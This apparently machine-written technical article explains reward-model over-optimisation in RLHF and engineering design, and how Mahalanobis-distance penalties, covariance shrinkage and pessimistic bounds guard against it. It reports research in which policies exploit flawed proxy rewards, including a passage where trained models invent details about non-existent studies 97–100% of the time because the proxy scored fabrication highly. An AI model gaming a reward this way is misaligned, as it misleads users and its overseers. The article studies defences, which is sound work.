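# Mahalanobis-distance penalties as a guard against over-optimising a learned reward model

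## Why optimisers leave the region where a learned objective is accurate

A learned objective, or proxy, is a function fitted to data that stands in for something harder to measure, such as the helpfulness of an answer. Searching for candidates with high proxy scores usually finds better ones at first. If the search continues, the score keeps rising while actual quality levels off or falls, which is called over-optimisation. A Mahalanobis-distance penalty is one proposed guard, which lowers the scores of candidates unlike the data. Whether it helps depends on where learned objectives are inaccurate and why searches tend to end up there.

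The best-studied case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of tuning language models to human preferences. In RLHF, the learned objective is a reward model, a network that gives each response a single score.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Nobody has a formula for a good summary, so *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used human comparisons. Labellers saw a Reddit post with two summaries of it and picked the better one. The published dataset contains about 65,000 of these choices. The researchers then took the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, a language model already trained to imitate human-written summaries, and added a final layer that outputs one number.

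The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into a probability. For responses A and B to the same prompt, with scores r(A) and r(B), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write it as:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary (Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero). The comparisons provide no direct evidence about responses unlike any that the labellers saw, but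 the network still scores those responses by extrapolation.

### Two ways of optimising against the score

Best-of-n selection is the simpler method. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The language model does not change.

In reinforcement learning, the model under training, known as the policy, starts as a copy of the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. After each batch of responses, an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. After hundreds or thousands of these steps, the policy can produce text that the SFT model would almost never have produced.

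To hold the policy back, developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward. Write p(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and q(y|x) for the probability under the SFT model. The policy then trains on:

r(x, y) − β · log[ p(y|x) / q(y|x) ]

The penalty weight β sets how much a given departure reduces the reward. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, measured in nats. It is zero when the models behave identically. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the term discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its responses from straying too far from those the reward model was trained on. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes the term as the regulariser in most RLHF implementations as of 2026.

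KL divergence also roughly measures how hard a system has optimised. For best-of-n sampling it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 4.5 nats for 256 samples and only 10 nats for 60,000. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and runs can exceed 200 nats.

### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Even if a reward model's errors are random and average zero, choosing the highest-scoring output favours outputs whose scores are too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) proved in *The Optimizer's Curse* that, for decisions in general, the chosen option should be expected to turn out worse than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. Their illustration, quoted in the forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth exactly zero, with independent estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the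 chosen option is overestimated by that much on average. With thirty options, the figure is about 2.

Every estimate in that example is equally noisy. If the estimates for half of two hundred worthless options were instead ten times noisier than the rest, the option with the highest estimate would almost always come from the noisy half. A learned objective's errors are likewise usually larger where it had little training data. A search that doesn't account for data density will therefore drift towards sparse regions, because the largest overestimates are there.

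*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model has three possible outputs, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and true acceptabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% acceptability and 40% a spurious feature, which is large enough for the rare, worst output to get the highest reward. Ordinary samples are unlikely to reveal this error, because nearly all of them are one of the two common outputs, which the reward ranks correctly. Under a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy multiplies each output's original probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales. The rare output starts out 24.5 times less likely than the best one, so it becomes the most likely output if β is small enough that its lead in reward over the best one exceeds β log 24.5, or about 3.2β.

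An error in the proxy does not always mislead the optimiser. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a proxy overstates every candidate's score by the same constant, the ranking does not change and best-of-n selection loses nothing. The damage comes from errors that correlate with whatever the search favours.

### A wine outside the data

The same thing happens when the inputs are a dozen or so measurements instead of text. In *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*, Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022) imagined a producer with chemical measurements and a critics' score for each of many wines. They trained a neural network to predict the score from the chemistry, then used an optimiser to find the chemistry with the highest predicted score.

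The optimiser returned a wine with high acidity and high pH. In the records, wines with higher acidity tend to have lower pH, as more acidic liquids generally do. No recorded wine had this combination, but checking one property at a time would have missed that, because the optimiser had kept each property within its scaled range of 0 to 1.

Shi and colleagues identified two problems with this result. The wine may be impossible to make, and even if someone could make it, the predicted score would mean little, because the training data contained nothing like it and the network's error there is unknown. Choosing a more accurate network may not help. Analysts select predictive models for their average performance on held-out data, which comes from the same population as the training data and so contains no such wines. When the team added a constraint to keep solutions near the recorded data,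 the optimiser returned a wine that fitted the usual relation between acidity and pH.

### The measured rise and fall

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the pattern with human judges. They trained a series of policies against an early reward model, with penalties of different strengths, and had labellers compare the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

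Human labels are too expensive for mapping the whole curve, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the truth (the "gold" reward) and labelled 100,000 comparisons. Smaller proxies, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels, and the team optimised against the proxies while watching the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants fitted to each proxy, the gold score followed:

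- best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

Both curves rise, peak and fall. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the gain is zero. The team chose this formula using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then held at 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their peaks came later and higher. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but did not improve the curve, although the team warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

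Wolf and colleagues found more severe over-optimisation in 2025, using a small policy of 410 million parameters and a very light KL penalty. Once the KL divergence passed roughly 200 nats, the gold score fell below zero. They then collected fresh comparisons on the policy's latest responses, retrained the reward model and started again, for four rounds. Some over-optimisation remained, but the collapse did not return, even when the reward model trained only on the newest batch of comparisons, which was no larger than the original one. This is fairly good evidence that the location of the data mattered, not just the amount.

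Over-optimisation can also happen when the proxy is not a network trained on preferences. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the proxy was a language model that graded medical answers against a checklist. A stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

However, the gold score can level off instead of falling sharply. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of one to two billion parameters under an ordinary KL penalty. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in gold score, yet the gold score dropped by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. The team attributes this to the penalty, and the gold score did fall further in an exploratory run with a weaker one. Wolf and colleagues used a penalty weight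 fifty times smaller than Wang and Du's standard setting, which may explain much of the difference in results, though the two teams measured reward on different scales, so the numbers are only loosely comparable.

### Error far from the data and error among ordinary candidates

Some kinds of random noise cannot by themselves make the average true reward fall as the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues showed this for a proxy equal to the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score then adds, on average, a fixed fraction of a point of true reward. This fraction is the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of the two variances, so it is one half if the variances are equal.

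The gold scores did fall, so either the noise in the proxies was of some other kind or something besides noise contributed. Gao and colleagues expected the main cause to be error far from the data. In their example, if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model learns that longer is always better and continues to reward length well past the point where it helps. A distance penalty targets this error. Very long answers are unusual, so the penalty can offset their unwarranted reward.

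Learned reward models also make errors on ordinary responses, some random and some consistent. Wang and colleagues asked their models about 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that do not exist. Before any reinforcement learning, the SFT models invented details in 83% and 95% of cases. On those responses, one of the proxies scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above an admission of uncertainty. Policies trained against that proxy invented details 97% to 100% of the time. Wang and colleagues did not measure distances, but the SFT models typically invented details, so a penalty on distance from typical answers would have been small for invented ones.

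The boundary between the two kinds of error is not sharp. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model was biased towards longer summaries even among ordinary ones. When a human edit improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model preferred the edit 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. This bias is a modest error near the data but can become a large one far from it. The distinction still matters in practice because a remedy for one error can leave the other unchanged. In Gao and colleagues' analysis, retraining the reward model on fresh data reduces the losses from optimising too far but does not change the share of each gain in learned reward that is noise.

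### The same problem in engineering and molecular design

Engineers, chemists and biologists know the problem as offline model-based optimisation. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, review its uses in protein engineering, materials discovery and the design of neural networks. The designer has a fixed table of past designs with their measured properties, and new measurements are too expensive or impossible. A neural network learns to predict the property from the design. The designer then starts from some design and repeatedly nudges it in the direction that most increases the prediction:

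new design = old design + step size × gradient of the prediction

The update rule does not refer to the training data, so enough steps can carry the design wherever the predicted score increases. Kim and colleagues call this objective hacking. The retraining that helped Wolf and colleagues is not an option here because it needs new measurements, so any safeguard has to come from the existing data.

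One guard against over-optimisation is to lower each new candidate's score by a penalty that grows with its Mahalanobis distance from a set of ordinary candidates. This distance uses the ordinary candidates' mean and covariance to measure how many standard deviations the new candidate is from the mean, accounting for correlations between features. In language-model training, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) applies this penalty to the reward model's internal representation of each response, using the SFT model's responses as the ordinary candidates.

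## How the distance is computed and turned into a penalty

Computing the distance starts with a reference sample of ordinary candidates, such as the SFT model's responses or an engineer's past designs. Each candidate must be converted to a list of k numbers, called its features. In Shi and colleagues' wine data, each wine's chemical measurements were already such a list. For a text response, the features are usually the activations in a late layer of the reward model, and there can be thousands.

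The calculation then needs two summaries of the reference sample:

- the mean μ, which lists the average of each feature
- the covariance matrix Σ, a k × k table with each feature's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features elsewhere

The Mahalanobis distance of a candidate x is:

d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

With a single feature, the distance d is the number of standard deviations between x and the mean. With several features, the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations that go against the correlations in the sample. Changing a feature's units, say from grams to milligrams, does not change d.

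The Indian statistician Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis developed the measure while analysing body measurements of Anglo-Indians in Calcutta to see which other groups they most resembled. McLachlan (1999), in *Mahalanobis Distance*, dates the proposal to 1930, although the usual citation is Mahalanobis (1936), *On the generalized distance in Statistics*. The original measure compared the averages of two groups, assuming that both vary around their averages in the same way. A guard against over-optimisation replaces one of the averages with a single candidate.

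### An example with two correlated features

Take two features that each have mean zero and standard deviation one, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both 2.83 from the mean in a straight line. At both points, each feature is two standard deviations from its own average, which is not very unusual. But with a correlation this strong, a high value of one feature nearly always comes with a high value of the other. For this covariance matrix the formula becomes:

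d² = (x₁² − 1.8·x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19

The squared Mahalanobis distance is 4.2 for (2, 2) and 80 for (2, −2). The second point is much farther away because its coordinates go against the correlation in the data, as do the measurements of a wine with both high acidity and high pH.

Whitening explains the gap between 4.2 and 80. This operation rotates the axes until the features are uncorrelated, then divides each new coordinate by its standard deviation. The cloud of reference candidates becomes round, and the Mahalanobis distance equals straight-line distance in the new coordinates. In the example, the rotated axes are the two diagonals. The variance is 1.9 along the diagonal where the features rise together and 0.1 along the diagonal where one rises as the other falls. One point lies on each axis, and both have a squared length of 8 before whitening, so their squared Mahalanobis distances are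 8/1.9 ≈ 4.2 and 8/0.1 = 80.

With k features there are k such axes, and d² is the sum of k terms, each the squared coordinate along one axis divided by the variance along that axis. Guillot, Godichon-Baggioni and colleagues compute the distance this way in *Streaming robust covariance estimation and sequential outlier detection* (2026) to avoid inverting the covariance matrix directly.

### From distance to probability

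If the reference distribution is Gaussian, the distance also determines how likely a candidate is:

log density of x = constant − d(x)²/2

Ranking candidates by distance is then the same as ranking them by density, and subtracting a multiple of d² from the reward is the same as adding a multiple of the log-density. In the example, the density at (2, −2) is about 3 × 10¹⁶ times lower than at (2, 2).

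The Gaussian assumption also gives a threshold. After whitening, an ordinary candidate's coordinates are k independent standard normal variables, so d², the sum of their squares, follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom, which has mean k and standard deviation √(2k). For two features, 99% of ordinary candidates have d² below 9.2. At that threshold, (2, 2) passes and (2, −2) fails by a wide margin. The 99% threshold is 23 for 10 features, 136 for 100 and 1,107 for 1,000.

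The law implies that when there are many features, ordinary candidates are far from the mean. With 1,000 features, their distance is about 32, and nearly all are between 29 and 34. A penalty on distance therefore favours candidates unusually close to the mean over typical ones.

The squared distances of neural network representations often don't follow the chi-squared distribution, so a threshold from a table may be badly off. It is safer to measure the distances of ordinary candidates and set the threshold at, say, their 99th percentile. Guillot and colleagues make a lighter correction by rescaling all the squared distances so that their median matches the chi-squared median. This works only if the squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution apart from their scale.

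### Estimating the covariance from a limited sample

Nobody knows the true μ and Σ, and estimating Σ takes a lot of data. For 1,000 features it has about 500,000 separate entries. When μ and Σ come from m reference samples, the squared distance of a fresh candidate from a Gaussian follows a scaled F distribution, which Guillot and colleagues give as:

d² ~ (m + 1)/m · k(m − 1)/(m − k) · F(k, m − k)

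With 100 features and 200 samples, half of all fresh ordinary candidates have a squared distance above 200. Nearly all of them would exceed the chi-squared threshold of 136 and look like outliers. With 10,000 samples, the average squared distance is 101, close to the ideal value of 100.

The threshold should be set using ordinary candidates that were not used to estimate the covariance matrix. The samples used for the estimate have an average squared distance of k(m − 1)/m, or 99.5 for k = 100 and m = 200 samples, however poor the estimate is. If there are too few candidates to set some aside, McLachlan describes leaving out each sample in turn and measuring its distance from the rest.

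The estimate fails completely when there are fewer samples than features. A covariance matrix from m samples has at most m − 1 directions with any variance, and in the others the formula divides by zero. A common workaround, the pseudoinverse, drops those directions from the sum. This is a bad choice if an optimiser is going to search against the distance, because a candidate could then move arbitrarily far in a direction where no reference sample varied without changing d. When m is only slightly larger than k, the smallest variances are inaccurate, and *Optimal Recovery of Precision Matrix for Mahalanobis Distance* (2019) notes that inverting the matrix makes these errors immense.

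Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how much sample size matters when a chatbot that handles a fixed list of request types has to detect requests of other types. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model whose representation has 768 features, on five examples of each type. They then measured a new request's distance from the nearest type's mean, using one covariance matrix for all types.

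When the team computed the covariance matrix from 60 examples, an off-list request was further away than a listed one 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they kept the same training regime but computed the matrix from about 30,000 examples, the figure rose to 99%, so the representation already contained the necessary information. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, even though there were more than 400 features.

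Thirty thousand examples are often unavailable, and the standard remedy is shrinkage. It blends the estimated matrix with a simple one that has the same variance in every direction:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α) · Σ + α · (average variance) · I

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and α is between 0 and 1. Every direction now has some variance, so movement in any direction adds to the distance. The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses α from the data by minimising the expected squared error of the matrix. Talur and colleagues found that a fixed α of 0.1 worked just as well. With five examples per request type, it raised detection from 85% to 94% on one dataset, from 77% to 90% on another and from 71% to 95% on a third. It made almost no difference on a dataset with 150 request types, which therefore had many more examples in total.

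Shrinkage also reduces the distance in directions where the variance really is small. In the two-feature example, an α of 0.1 raises the smaller variance from 0.1 to 0.19, which cuts the squared distance of (2, −2) from 80 to 42. That point is still far beyond the threshold, but a milder violation might fall below it.

A cruder fix is to keep the variances and set every covariance to zero. In Talur and colleagues' tests this did nearly as well as shrinkage. I would be wrong to carry that result over to optimisation, however,

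 because people wrote the off-list requests and no optimiser had selected them. With the covariances at zero, (2, 2) and (2, −2) have the same squared distance of 8, which is under the threshold of 9.2. An optimiser could break the correlation without the guard registering it.

A few strange candidates in the reference sample can also inflate the variances so much that other strange candidates, or even the same ones, look ordinary. Robust estimators reduce the effect of this contamination. For example, the minimum covariance determinant fits Σ to the most tightly clustered subset of the sample.

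### Subtracting the squared distance

The effect of a penalty is easiest to see when the reward is linear, r(x) = w · x, where w lists the weight of each feature. A reward model's output is usually linear in the representation fed to its final layer, because that layer computes a weighted sum. The derivations below let x be any vector, although actual responses produce only some vectors.

Without a guard, a linear reward has no maximum. With a squared penalty of weight λ, the optimiser maximises:

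w · x − λ · d(x)²

At the maximum, the gradient is zero, so w = 2λΣ⁻¹(x − μ). Solving for x gives:

x* = μ + Σw/(2λ)

The optimum is always finite, and doubling the penalty weight halves its distance from the mean. The optimiser moves in the direction Σw instead of w. If the reward in the two-feature example depends only on the first feature, so that w = (1, 0), then with λ = 1 the optimum is (0.5, 0.45). The second feature rises too, although it does not affect the reward, because the features are correlated and raising the first alone would incur a larger penalty.

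The standard deviation of the reward among ordinary candidates is s = √(wᵀΣw). The optimum is at distance s/(2λ), so the same penalty weight λ allows more movement when the reward varies more. A developer who wants the optimum at distance c can set λ to s/(2c).

### Subtracting the distance itself

Without the square, the outcome is all or nothing. After whitening, a candidate at distance t from the mean can gain at most t · s in reward, and it pays λ · t. Its best possible net gain is therefore:

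t · (s − λ)

If λ is greater than s, any movement away from μ loses more than it gains, so the optimum stays at μ. If λ is smaller than s, the net gain keeps growing with t, so the penalty does not limit the movement. Lecture notes by Davenport, Egerstedt and Romberg (2021) give the same argument for Euclidean length.

In the two-feature example with an unsquared penalty of weight λ = 1, a reward of w = (1, −1) has s = 0.45, which is below λ, so the optimum stays at the mean. A reward of w = (1, 1) has s = 1.95, which is above λ, so the penalised reward increases without limit. The squared penalty behaves differently because it increases faster the further the candidate is from the mean, while the unsquared penalty increases by λ for every unit of distance.

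This result is weaker when the reward is bounded or saturates. If no candidate's reward exceeds the mean's reward by more than R, the unsquared penalty outweighs any possible gain in reward beyond a distance of R/λ, so the optimum has d ≤ R/λ. Under the squared penalty, the limit is √(R/λ). With R = 5 and λ = 1, these limits are 5 and 2.2. A weak unsquared penalty can therefore still stop the search, but the stopping point depends on where the proxy flattens out, possibly in a region with no data.

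### Limits and filters

A hard limit leaves the reward alone and forbids any candidate with d(x) > c. For a linear reward, the optimiser goes straight to the boundary:

x* = μ + c · Σw/s

The direction is the same as under the squared penalty, but the distance is always c, however steep the reward is. The table compares the guards on the two-feature example, with a mean of zero, penalty weights of 1 and a limit at the 99% threshold.

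| Guard | Optimum for w = (1, 1) | Optimum for w = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | no limit |
| Subtract d² | (0.95, 0.95) | (0.05, −0.05) |
| Subtract d | no limit | (0, 0) |
| Require d ≤ 3.03 | (2.96, 2.96) | (0.68, −0.68) |

Shi and colleagues put a hard limit on the distance in their design problems. They wrote the limit in squared form, d² ≤ c², which commercial optimisation software accepts directly, and set c² to the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution. They recommended tuning c when the data are not Gaussian.

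A filter applies the same test to candidates that already exist. In best-of-n selection, the system discards every response beyond the threshold and picks the highest-scoring one that remains. *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* (2021) describes a similar filter for plant measurements such as temperatures, pressures and flow rates. The limit either keeps about 99.7% of the measurements or comes from a chi-squared test, and it may need some tuning to suit the quality of the data.

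With many features, a filter on best-of-n selection may do very little. The highest of 256 draws from a Gaussian is on average about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. If the reward is linear and the responses come from the reference distribution, choosing the highest-reward response of 256 adds about 7 to its expected squared distance. With two features, that raises the expected value from 2 to about 9, close to the 99% threshold. With 1,000 features, it rises from 1,000 to about 1,007, while the threshold is 1,107, so the filter would discard the chosen response only slightly more often than any other.

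### Hotelling's T² in process design

Chemical engineers have long used the squared Mahalanobis distance, computed from sample estimates, under the name Hotelling's T², which dates from 1931. MacGregor and Kourti (1995), in *Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes*, describe control charts that use it to monitor many process variables at once. *Product design through multivariate statistical analysis of process data* (1998) presents a way to find operating conditions that should yield a desired product and are consistent with how the plant has run before, and illustrates it on a simulated polyethylene reactor.

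*Systematizing product design by latent-variable modeling* (Arnese-Feffin, Facco and colleagues, 2024) describes how designers use T² in product design. A regression model compresses the process variables into a few latent variables and predicts product quality from them. The designer then runs the model backwards, from a target quality to the process settings. When there are more latent variables than quality targets, infinitely many settings give the same prediction. Adding a T² penalty to the objective selects one of them.

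The penalty is the squared Mahalanobis distance multiplied by a weight, commonly 1/T²lim, where T²lim is the confidence limit for ordinary data. With this weight, a candidate exactly at the limit has a penalty of one. The penalty also pulls the predicted quality away from the target and towards the average of past products. The team showed this on a small example with six past products and five process variables by raising the weight in steps from zero to nine times the common value. Requiring the model to hit the target exactly, and using the penalty only to choose among the settings that do, avoids this problem, but other constraints can make it impossible.

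Designers also impose T² ≤ T²lim as a hard limit. Arnese-Feffin and colleagues consider this unnecessary in many cases, because it makes the problem slower to solve and a well-weighted penalty already keeps the solution within the limit. Their argument depends on choosing the weight well, which can be hard because the distance of the optimum changes with the steepness of the objective, as the linear derivation above shows. A hard limit stays fixed regardless of that steepness.

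### Handing over to a fallback controller

The distance can also determine which of two controllers runs a system. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) describes such a switch for a particle accelerator. A controller trained by reinforcement learning sets the strengths of 22 magnets that focus the beam. It works quickly but may choose poor settings when the beam behaves in ways that were absent from training. The fallback, extremum seeking, makes small adjustments guided by the measured beam quality. It needs no model of the accelerator, but with 22 magnets it can be slow and can settle on a mediocre solution.

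The beam's profile consists of four curves measured at 4,000 positions, or 16,000 numbers in all. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and reconstructs it, reduces these to three features. Its training pushes the features towards a standard Gaussian, so Saxena and Scheinker set μ to zero and Σ to the identity matrix instead of estimating them. They also describe a general version with an estimated Σ, plus a small constant on its diagonal to keep the inversion stable. The rule is:

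- if d² ≤ τ, use the learned controller
- if d² > τ, use extremum seeking, starting from the learned controller's recommended settings

This switch measures the distance of the observed beam, whereas a penalty would measure the distance of the magnet settings that the controller proposes. Below the threshold, the learned controller acts as it would without a guard, so the switch does not discourage it from moving towards the threshold.

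To test the distance, Saxena and Scheinker simulated a magnet drifting by up to a metre, which never happened in training. The plotted distance rose with the drift, from roughly 2–4 for most profiles in the central part of the ordinary data to about 5–6 for those with the most drift. These values fit poorly with a chi-squared threshold. If they are unsquared, the ordinary ones are too large, because three standard normal features give an average distance of 1.6. If they are squared, the drifted ones are unremarkable, because 11% of ordinary profiles should exceed 6. Saxena and Scheinker calibrate τ for each system, since lowering it makes the handover happen sooner and raising it risks a late intervention. They left a full evaluation of the combined controller to future work.

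## When the distance bounds the reward model's error

A large Mahalanobis distance shows that a candidate is unusual, but not necessarily that its score is wrong. The distance does limit how wrong the score can be in one setting, where the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and the covariance matches the data that trained the reward model. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, gave the argument for this limit in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed record of past decisions and their outcomes. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, adapted it to human preferences.

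### The range of plausible weights

Suppose the true reward of a candidate with features x is w\* · x, where w\* is an unknown list of weights. Training on n comparisons produces an estimate ŵ. For each comparison, let z be the difference between the two responses' features. The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on w\* · z, so a comparison gives information about the weights in the direction z and in no other. A k × k matrix summarises how much the pairs differed in each direction:

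V = average of z zᵀ over the n comparisons

Zhu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights satisfy:

(w\* − ŵ)ᵀ V (w\* − ŵ) ≤ b²

This describes an ellipsoid centred on ŵ. It is narrow in directions where the pairs often differed a lot and wide where they hardly differed. The radius b is proportional to √((k + log(1/δ))/n), so quadrupling the number of comparisons halves it. If V has no inverse, adding a small multiple of the identity matrix makes it invertible, as shrinkage does for a covariance matrix, but also increases the radius.

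### From weights to rewards

The error in a candidate's score is (ŵ − w\*) · x. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. Multiplying one vector by the square root of V and the other by its inverse leaves the dot product unchanged, so:

|(ŵ − w\*) · x| = |V^½(ŵ − w\*) · V^−½x| ≤ b · √(xᵀV⁻¹x)

The lowest reward that any weights in the ellipsoid give to x is therefore:

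ŵ · x − b · √(xᵀV⁻¹x)

Pessimism means optimising this lower bound instead of the estimate ŵ · x. The term after the minus sign is the margin of error.

In the earlier example with two features and a correlation of 0.9, suppose V is twice the covariance matrix and b is 0.2. The pairs differed mostly along the diagonal where both features rise together, so the weight is uncertain by only 0.10 in that direction, compared with 0.45 along the other diagonal. The margin of error is therefore 0.29 at (2, 2) and 1.26 at (2, −2).

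If the ellipsoid contains w\*, the bound holds for all candidates at once, so no amount of optimisation can find a candidate whose error exceeds the margin. A confidence interval for a single candidate lacks this property, because picking the highest of many estimates favours the ones that are too high.

The derivation holds for features with any distribution, not only Gaussian ones, provided that the true reward is linear in them and V comes from the comparisons that trained the model. Jin and colleagues' version for recorded decisions holds even if an adversary chooses which actions to record, as long as the outcomes come from the real decision problem.

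### What pessimism guarantees

Write r(x) for the true reward, r̂(x) for the estimate and u(x) for the margin of error. Let x̂ be the candidate with the highest lower bound and x° any other candidate. Then:

r(x̂) ≥ r̂(x̂) − u(x̂) ≥ r̂(x°) − u(x°) ≥ r(x°) − 2u(x°)

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because x̂ has the highest lower bound. So x̂ is worse than x° by at most twice the margin at x°. If the data cover one good candidate well, the optimiser does nearly as well as that candidate, however badly the reward model overrates other candidates. Jin and colleagues proved this for sequences of decisions, where the margins add up.

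In the simplest case, there are a few separate actions that share no features. The margin is then proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the action appears in the data. An action tried once therefore gets ten times the penalty of one tried a hundred times. Algorithms that can still gather data often add the same term to the reward to encourage exploration of uncertain actions, whereas pessimistic algorithms subtract it.

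For preference data, Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four possible responses in which picking the highest-scoring one loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons there are. The loss from the pessimistic choice shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. They also proved that, up to a constant factor, no method improves on pessimism's worst-case loss across problems with similar coverage.

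### Getting from this bound to the Mahalanobis distance

The margin so far measures distance from the origin, whereas the Mahalanobis distance starts from a mean. Comparisons supply the reason to change the starting point, because they only ever determine differences in reward. It makes more sense to bound a candidate's lead over some reference vector v:

lead of x over v ≥ ŵ · (x − v) − b · √((x − v)ᵀV⁻¹(x − v))

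Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two responses, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Both responses have the same first feature, so comparing them gives no information about its weight, and the margin measured from the origin can be arbitrarily large. Measuring from v = (1, 0) instead cancels the unknown weight, so the margin is at most b. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

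If both responses in each pair are independent draws from the reference distribution, their difference has twice the covariance of a single draw, so V is close to 2Σ. Setting v to the mean μ then gives a margin of (b/√2) · d(x), where d is the Mahalanobis distance. Pessimism in this case means subtracting the unsquared distance with a penalty weight of b/√2.

The theory is much less useful for choosing that weight. Zhu and colleagues' radius includes an unspecified constant and a factor 1/γ, which is at least 4 and grows exponentially with the largest possible reward. If rewards can reach 5 in magnitude, the factor is about 150. Even with a factor of 4, a constant of 1, 1,000 features and 65,000 comparisons, the margin for an ordinary response, at a distance of about 32, is 11 points of reward. A lead of three points already corresponds to a 95% preference. In practice developers tune the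 weight, and then they no longer know the probability that the bound holds.

A different account of pessimism leads to the squared distance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single reward with a probability distribution over rewards. Under a KL penalty of weight β, their pessimistic reward is −β · log E[exp(−r/β)]. If the uncertainty about r is Gaussian with variance σ², this equals the mean reward minus σ²/(2β). In a linear model with Gaussian uncertainty about the weights, σ² is a squared distance of the same kind. The Gaussian describes beliefs about the reward, so the features don't need to be Gaussian here either.

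### A claimed proof of equivalence

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* presents its penalty as theoretically equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning. The penalty uses the unsquared distance in a compressed representation, produced by an encoder trained to keep information that predicts human preferences and discard the rest. The proof, in an appendix, follows the derivation above but uses the covariance of SFT responses in place of V.

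Two weak-looking steps turn out to be harmless. The team derives the bound around the origin and inserts the reference vector v afterwards, with only an informal justification. Zhu and colleagues' version has v in place from the start and arrives at the same formula. The proof also assumes that the features average zero, which the encoder's training encourages but does not ensure. This assumption is unnecessary, because any shared mean cancels when one response's features are subtracted from the other's. (If the mean were exactly zero, v would be zero too, and inserting it would change nothing.)

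A third step does change the objective. The proof starts from the worst case for the policy's average reward, where one set of weights applies to all responses. It then takes the worst case for each response separately and treats the two as equal, although in general the second is lower. Consider a policy identical to the SFT model, with 1,000 Gaussian features. Its average feature vector is μ, so the margin on its average lead over μ is zero. Yet each response is about 32 from μ, and the per-response penalty includes all of that distance. A policy could reduce this penalty by making its responses less varied, even if their average stayed the same. The per-response version is still a valid lower bound, and it resembles Jin and colleagues' penalty on individual actions.

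The assumption of a linear reward is a bigger problem. The proof assumes the reward is a weighted sum of the encoder's features, but in the experiments a multilayer network converts those features to a reward. A small change in the features can then change the reward a lot in some places and hardly at all in others, and a bound on linear weights does not cover this. One could apply the argument to the network's last hidden layer, where the reward is linear, but the team measures the distance before the network. The theory also treats the features as fixed, although the encoder learned them from the same comparisons. Zhu and colleagues make the same simplification and acknowledge it.

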